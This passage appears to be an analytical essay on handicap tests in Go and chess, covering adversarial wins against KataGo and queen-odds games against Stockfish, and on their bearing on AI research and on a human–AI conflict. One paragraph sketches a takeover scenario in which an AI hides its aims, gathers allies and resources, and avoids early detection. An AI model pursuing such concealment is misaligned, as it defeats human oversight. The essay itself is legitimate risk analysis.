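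A handicap match doesn't fully measure an engine's strength in normal play or its resistance to attack, because it tests the engine against one opponent, who usually plays normal Go. Shin Jin-seo won two games after taking two stones, and observers did not attribute his wins to an exploitable flaw in the engine. Pelrine, a much weaker player, gave nine stones to an earlier version of KataGo and won. No single number for KataGo's lead over humans could have predicted both results. A fuller test would report the break-even handicap against professionals and the win rate of a new attacker trained with a stated amount of computation.

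### Why not chess?

Chess has no well-known equivalent of Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against a full-strength Go engine. People have looked for weaknesses in chess engines, as Pablo Restrepo did by trying to block every position against Leela's odds bots. But Wang and colleagues attacked only Go programs, which they acknowledge may be unusually vulnerable. The possible reasons given below for this difference between chess and Go are conjecture.

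An engine's weaknesses may be easier to exploit in Go than in chess. A chessboard has 64 squares and a Go board 361 intersections, so a Go program has to judge much larger shapes, many of which it has rarely encountered. A chess mistake also tends to lose a piece or allow checkmate within a few moves, soon enough for search to find it, while a ring of stones in Go can look safe for dozens of moves. And because chess has draws, an engine that misjudges a position often draws instead of losing.

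KataGo and Stockfish also search differently. KataGo concentrates on moves its network rates highly, so it can examine millions of positions without correcting a blind spot in the network. Stockfish relies less on a network to choose which moves to examine. Chess programmers have also had decades to fix weaknesses that human opponents found. However, Leela learned chess by self-play and searches much as KataGo does, so if these explanations are right, it should have more such flaws than Stockfish.

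Researchers could test this by training attackers against both Leela and Stockfish, with the same method and amount of computation. If Leela lost often and Stockfish didn't, the cause would probably be how Leela learns and searches. If neither lost, the game would be the more likely explanation, though a better attacker might still succeed.

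## What handicap results say about AI outside games

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 blog post by the amateur chess player titotal, uses handicap games to argue that people could win a conflict with a much more intelligent AI. Titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish 14 about 3549, a gap at which the weaker player should score one point in about 1.3 million games. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. But Stockfish plays badly without a queen, and programs built for such games have since done far better.

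### An extra queen against Stockfish

The games took place on Lichess at the site's strongest setting, which gave Stockfish one second per move. The amateur still found queen odds easy when the engine searched more deeply. He or she tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At the start of a queen-odds game, the human has 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with.

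| Stockfish's missing material | Points | Games | Amateur's win rate | Stockfish's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 10 | 90% | about 720 |
| Two bishops | 6 | 4 | 50% | about 1100 |
| Rook | 5 | about 50 | 2% | about 1700 |

The middle row is based on four games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Rook odds were much harder for Stockfish's opponent than two-bishop odds, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so Stockfish played the opening with almost equal forces and often won material back before the opponent's extra rook came into play.

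Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He saw little point in discussing the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In reply, titotal argued that an amateur can expect to win with an extra queen. A hostile AI caught early might be far more intelligent than people but have far fewer resources. Miles's reasoning would also predict that Stockfish beats an 1100-rated player at queen odds, but Stockfish did not win.

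The author did not claim to know what advantage in a real conflict would be equivalent to a queen. It would have to be much larger than having 30% more people, since generals have won battles when heavily outnumbered. Secrets, new technology, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies favour the more intelligent side. But the human advantage could be enormous if all the world's armies faced an AI that still depended on people for electricity and servers.

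### Was Stockfish the right opponent?

A strong human would probably have done better than Stockfish at queen odds. In an older comment that titotal quotes, Larry Kaufman estimated who breaks even with whom when the stronger player gives a knight:

| Stronger player | Weaker player | Value of the knight in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

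If we add up the handicaps in the first three rows, a player rated 2400 could give a player rated 1100 three knights, about a queen's worth of material, and break even. Handicaps may not add up exactly, but Stockfish did far worse, with a performance rating of 720. Hikaru Nakamura has deliberately given away his queen early in many games of fast online chess and still reached a rating of about 2500. The experimenter also suspected that a grandmaster might do better than an engine at these odds by choosing traps to suit the opponent.

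The essayist Gwern replied that Stockfish's developers had never trained it for such games. Good play never leads to an opening position with one queen missing, so an engine tuned on normal games has had little training on it. The human still has all the usual pieces and can play familiar moves, which makes the real advantage larger than a queen. Another reader objected that Stockfish constantly has to evaluate positions where it is a queen down, if only to avoid them. Others thought the bigger problem was that Stockfish doesn't try to trick weak opponents. One suggested training an engine to do this on the huge collections of online games, which is close to what Leela's developers later did.

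By March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even with Leela at queen odds. The author's blitz rating was 1200, which implies a score of about one point in 2,400 games. Leela does worse in slower games, where its rating has been as low as about 2000. Against that rating, the author's slower-game rating of 1600 implies a score of 9%. One player rated about 2100 beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt, but needed more than 50 very fast games to beat Leela once at queen odds.

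So the 90% result mostly measured a weakness in Stockfish. It doesn't show how large an advantage people would need against an AI that had learned to play well from a losing position. The more general point still holds, because some handicap is always too large. Joel Benjamin scored 94% with an extra queen against a Leela bot built for odds games, and a lone king cannot checkmate anyone. Miles's rule therefore fails if it is meant to cover every imbalance of resources. But these examples don't show where the limit lies, and in chess the limit moved from the level of an 1100-rated amateur to roughly that of an International Master in about two years, mostly because programmers began to work on the problem.

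Chess also fixes the handicap before the game and makes the stronger side play despite it. Outside chess, an AI with few resources could wait, hide its aims, find allies or acquire more resources before anyone knew there was a conflict. The scenario in which people have the extra queen assumes that they catch the AI early, so much of the disagreement is about whether they would detect it in time. Chess players also take turns, so an engine that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still makes one move at a time. An AI with the same speed advantage outside chess might take a thousand actions before its opponent took one.

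### Is there as much room above human level elsewhere?

Chess engines kept improving just as fast after they passed the human champion, and some people infer that AI will go far beyond human level in other fields too. The record supports the idea that human ability is not a natural barrier, at least for programs that can learn without copying humans. How far they can go beyond it depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, no program can play better than a careful child, and in backgammon the dice leave very little room to outperform the best players.

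*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from February 2025, argues that computers beat us by less at chess than at multiplication because chess involves both strategic patterns, which human brains handle reasonably well, and exploring thousands of lines of play, which they handle badly. On this view, the room above human level in a task depends on how poorly the task suits the human brain as well as on its difficulty.

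*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. It predicts that AI will outperform people as it does in chess in relatively few real-world tasks, because the speed of human thought is rarely the main limitation. Narayanan gives chess as an example of a task with a computational limit, writing as one with an intrinsic limit, and medical research as one where people mainly lack knowledge. The essay also makes two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

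The argument about forecasting is that some events are too random for anyone to predict well. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and we score forecasts by their squared error, a perfect forecaster who says 70% has an average error of 0.21, barely better than the 0.22 of one who says 80%. But how random an event looks depends on what the forecaster knows. If a better-informed forecaster could divide those events into equal groups with chances of 95% and 45%, the average error would fall to about 0.15. So human forecasters may be near the limit for the information they use but could still be far from the limit for all the information that exists.

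Games are also easy for AI to practise on a large scale. AlphaZero needed hours of self-play to master chess. Self-driving cars also improved by driving, collecting data and driving better, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let unfinished cars practise on a large scale. This is a good reason to expect slower progress outside games, though it doesn't show that AI's eventual limits are lower there. Tasks that a computer can check exactly, such as formal proofs or programs with thorough tests, are closer to games in how easily AI can practise them.

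Even in chess, people have misjudged how close engines were to perfect play. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten supposed that an engine makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and that a game lasts 50 moves. The engine would then play about half its games without a mistake and draw those against a perfect opponent. It would score at least 25%, which puts its rating no more than 200 points below that of perfect play. Felten used Kenneth Regan's estimate that perfect play would rate 3600, put the best engines at 3400 to 3500, and expected ratings to level off within a few years. The best engines have since passed 3600 on several rating lists, although these use different scales from Regan's.

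### From Elo per decade to AI research

Another argument applies the rate of progress in chess to AI research. From the 1960s, computers became 100 to 1,000 times faster each decade and chess programs gained about 400 Elo points a decade, so the programs took several decades to get from beginner to champion. If AI's ability to do AI research rises in the same way, it should pass through the human range at a steady rate, perhaps faster than chess programs did because spending is growing quickly, and then speed up once AI helps to improve itself.

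The chess figure is about right, since programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. But AI research has no Elo rating. We could create one by giving two teams the same problem and counting the better result as a win, but the rating would depend heavily on how much luck affects the results. Suppose both teams try to speed up a program, and team A's version is on average one percentage point faster than team B's. If the difference varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of ten points, A wins 54% of the time and leads by 28 Elo. If the standard deviation is half a point, A wins 98% of the time and leads by about 650 Elo, although its extra skill has the same practical value in both cases.

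Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Princeton CITP describes ExpElo, the exponential of the Elo rating, which works like the strength number *γ* in Neumann and Gros's experiments. A gain of 400 Elo points a decade is a straight line in Elo but tenfold growth per decade in ExpElo. Felten prefers Elo because chess federations chose it to classify human players. A reader objected that we can only rank players from worse to better, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten replied that this is arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have natural measures, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly.

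The choice of scale matters most when AI improves itself. In an earlier post, Princeton CITP used chess to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design better machines at an ever faster rate. In chess, exponential growth in computing had produced only linear growth in Elo. If designing machines follows the same pattern, the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. An increase in intelligence from 100 units to 10,000 would then only double the rate, and intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

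This conclusion depends on using Elo. On the *γ* scale, strength grows as a power of computation. If we let intelligence *I* take the place of computation and make the rate of progress proportional to *γ*, we get

rate of progress ∝ *I*^*α*

With the exponents measured in Connect Four and Hex, the same reasoning gives very different futures:

| Measure of design ability | Rate of progress | Intelligence after time *t* |
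|---|---|---|
| Elo | log *I* | grows roughly as *t* log *t* |
| *γ*, as in Connect Four | *I*^0.55 | grows roughly as *t*^2.2 |
| *γ*, as in Hex | *I*^1.3 | becomes infinite in a finite time |

None of these is a forecast, since nobody has shown that designing AI resembles any of the three games. But they show that a straight line on an Elo chart is compatible with both an explosion and slow growth. The last row also leaves out the time needed for each round of improvement. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. If training each new model took at least a month, growth could still be very fast, but it could not become infinite in a finite time.

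Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of runaway growth rest on assumptions with too little support. That seems right about the inference from games to runaway growth. But diminishing returns don't show that AI would be weak. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. A slight advantage at every step can add up over a long competition. For example, a lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64% in a single game, but about a 90% chance of winning a 21-game match without draws.

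### Handicaps for research and other work

A break-even handicap outside games is meaningful if both sides do the same task and an agreed measure scores the result. The handicap should come in small steps, as komi does in Go, and a larger one should reliably help the side that receives it. Time, staff, money and computing power can all be adjusted in small steps, but extra staff don't always help, since a hundred beginners may overlook what one expert sees. Both sides also need practice under the handicap, or the test will have the same problem as testing Stockfish without its queen. Researchers also need to be able to repeat the test on fresh tasks, which is much easier for programming than for war.

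Some researchers already use computing power as the handicap. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much training computation to match o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on tests of science and mathematics. The estimate comes from a curve relating computation to test scores, since Epoch AI did not train the larger model. Such estimates get less reliable as scores approach 100%. If ten times the computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten, going from 50% to 50.5% takes about 2% more computation, but going from 99% to 99.5% takes about 100% more. A half-point measurement error near 99% could therefore double the estimated handicap.

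In a 2025 thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland handicap an AI company by giving it fewer researchers and less time than a normal one, but the same total computing power. They argue that if this company would make much slower progress than a normal one, a company with far more and faster researchers should make much faster progress. The automated company they imagine has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. They think it would progress at least roughly 10 times as fast as a normal company, with a best guess of about 20 times.

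The two steps may differ in size, because limited computing power could hold back the automated company. Suppose a company with research labour *L* makes a fraction *L*/(1 + *L*) of the progress that its computing power allows, and a normal company has *L* = 1. With a tenth of the labour, progress falls from 50% of the maximum to 9%, less than a fifth as much. With ten times the labour, it rises to 91%, less than double. The effect of a handicap on one side of human level can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of an equal advantage on the other side.

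It is also hard to compare having more researchers with having better ones. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tentatively suggests that each tenfold increase in effective computing power, which includes the benefit of better algorithms, could improve an AI worker by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. That is about the difference between the best person in 44 and the best in 1,500. Above the level of the best human, there are no people to check the estimate against.

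Comparing people and AI at different budgets gives the closest equivalent to a measured break-even handicap. In 2024 the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts on a set of research-engineering tasks when each side had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead when each had eight. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI. The budget includes the cost of labour, experiments and running the AI, so the two sides can use quite different resources.

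METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. METR's own runs with AI agents were still preliminary in July 2026, so the AI results below are invented to show how the measure works. Suppose an AI achieves a 2% improvement for $1,000 and another two percentage points each time its budget doubles:

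| AI's budget | AI's improvement | Human budget for the same improvement | Break-even handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2% | $5,000 | 5 times |
| $4,000 | 6% | $15,000 | 3.8 times |
| $16,000 | 10% | $25,000 | 1.6 times |
| $64,000 | 14% | $35,000 | 0.5 times |

With small budgets, people need up to five times as much money to match the AI, but with large budgets the AI needs more money than they do. The two sides are equal at about $29,000, the expenditure horizon. The handicap varies with the budget, as the value of knight odds varies between blitz and classical chess, so a useful result would report it across the whole range of budgets. The horizon also depends on prices, and would rise to about $36,000 if AI costs halved, even if the AI's skill stayed the same.
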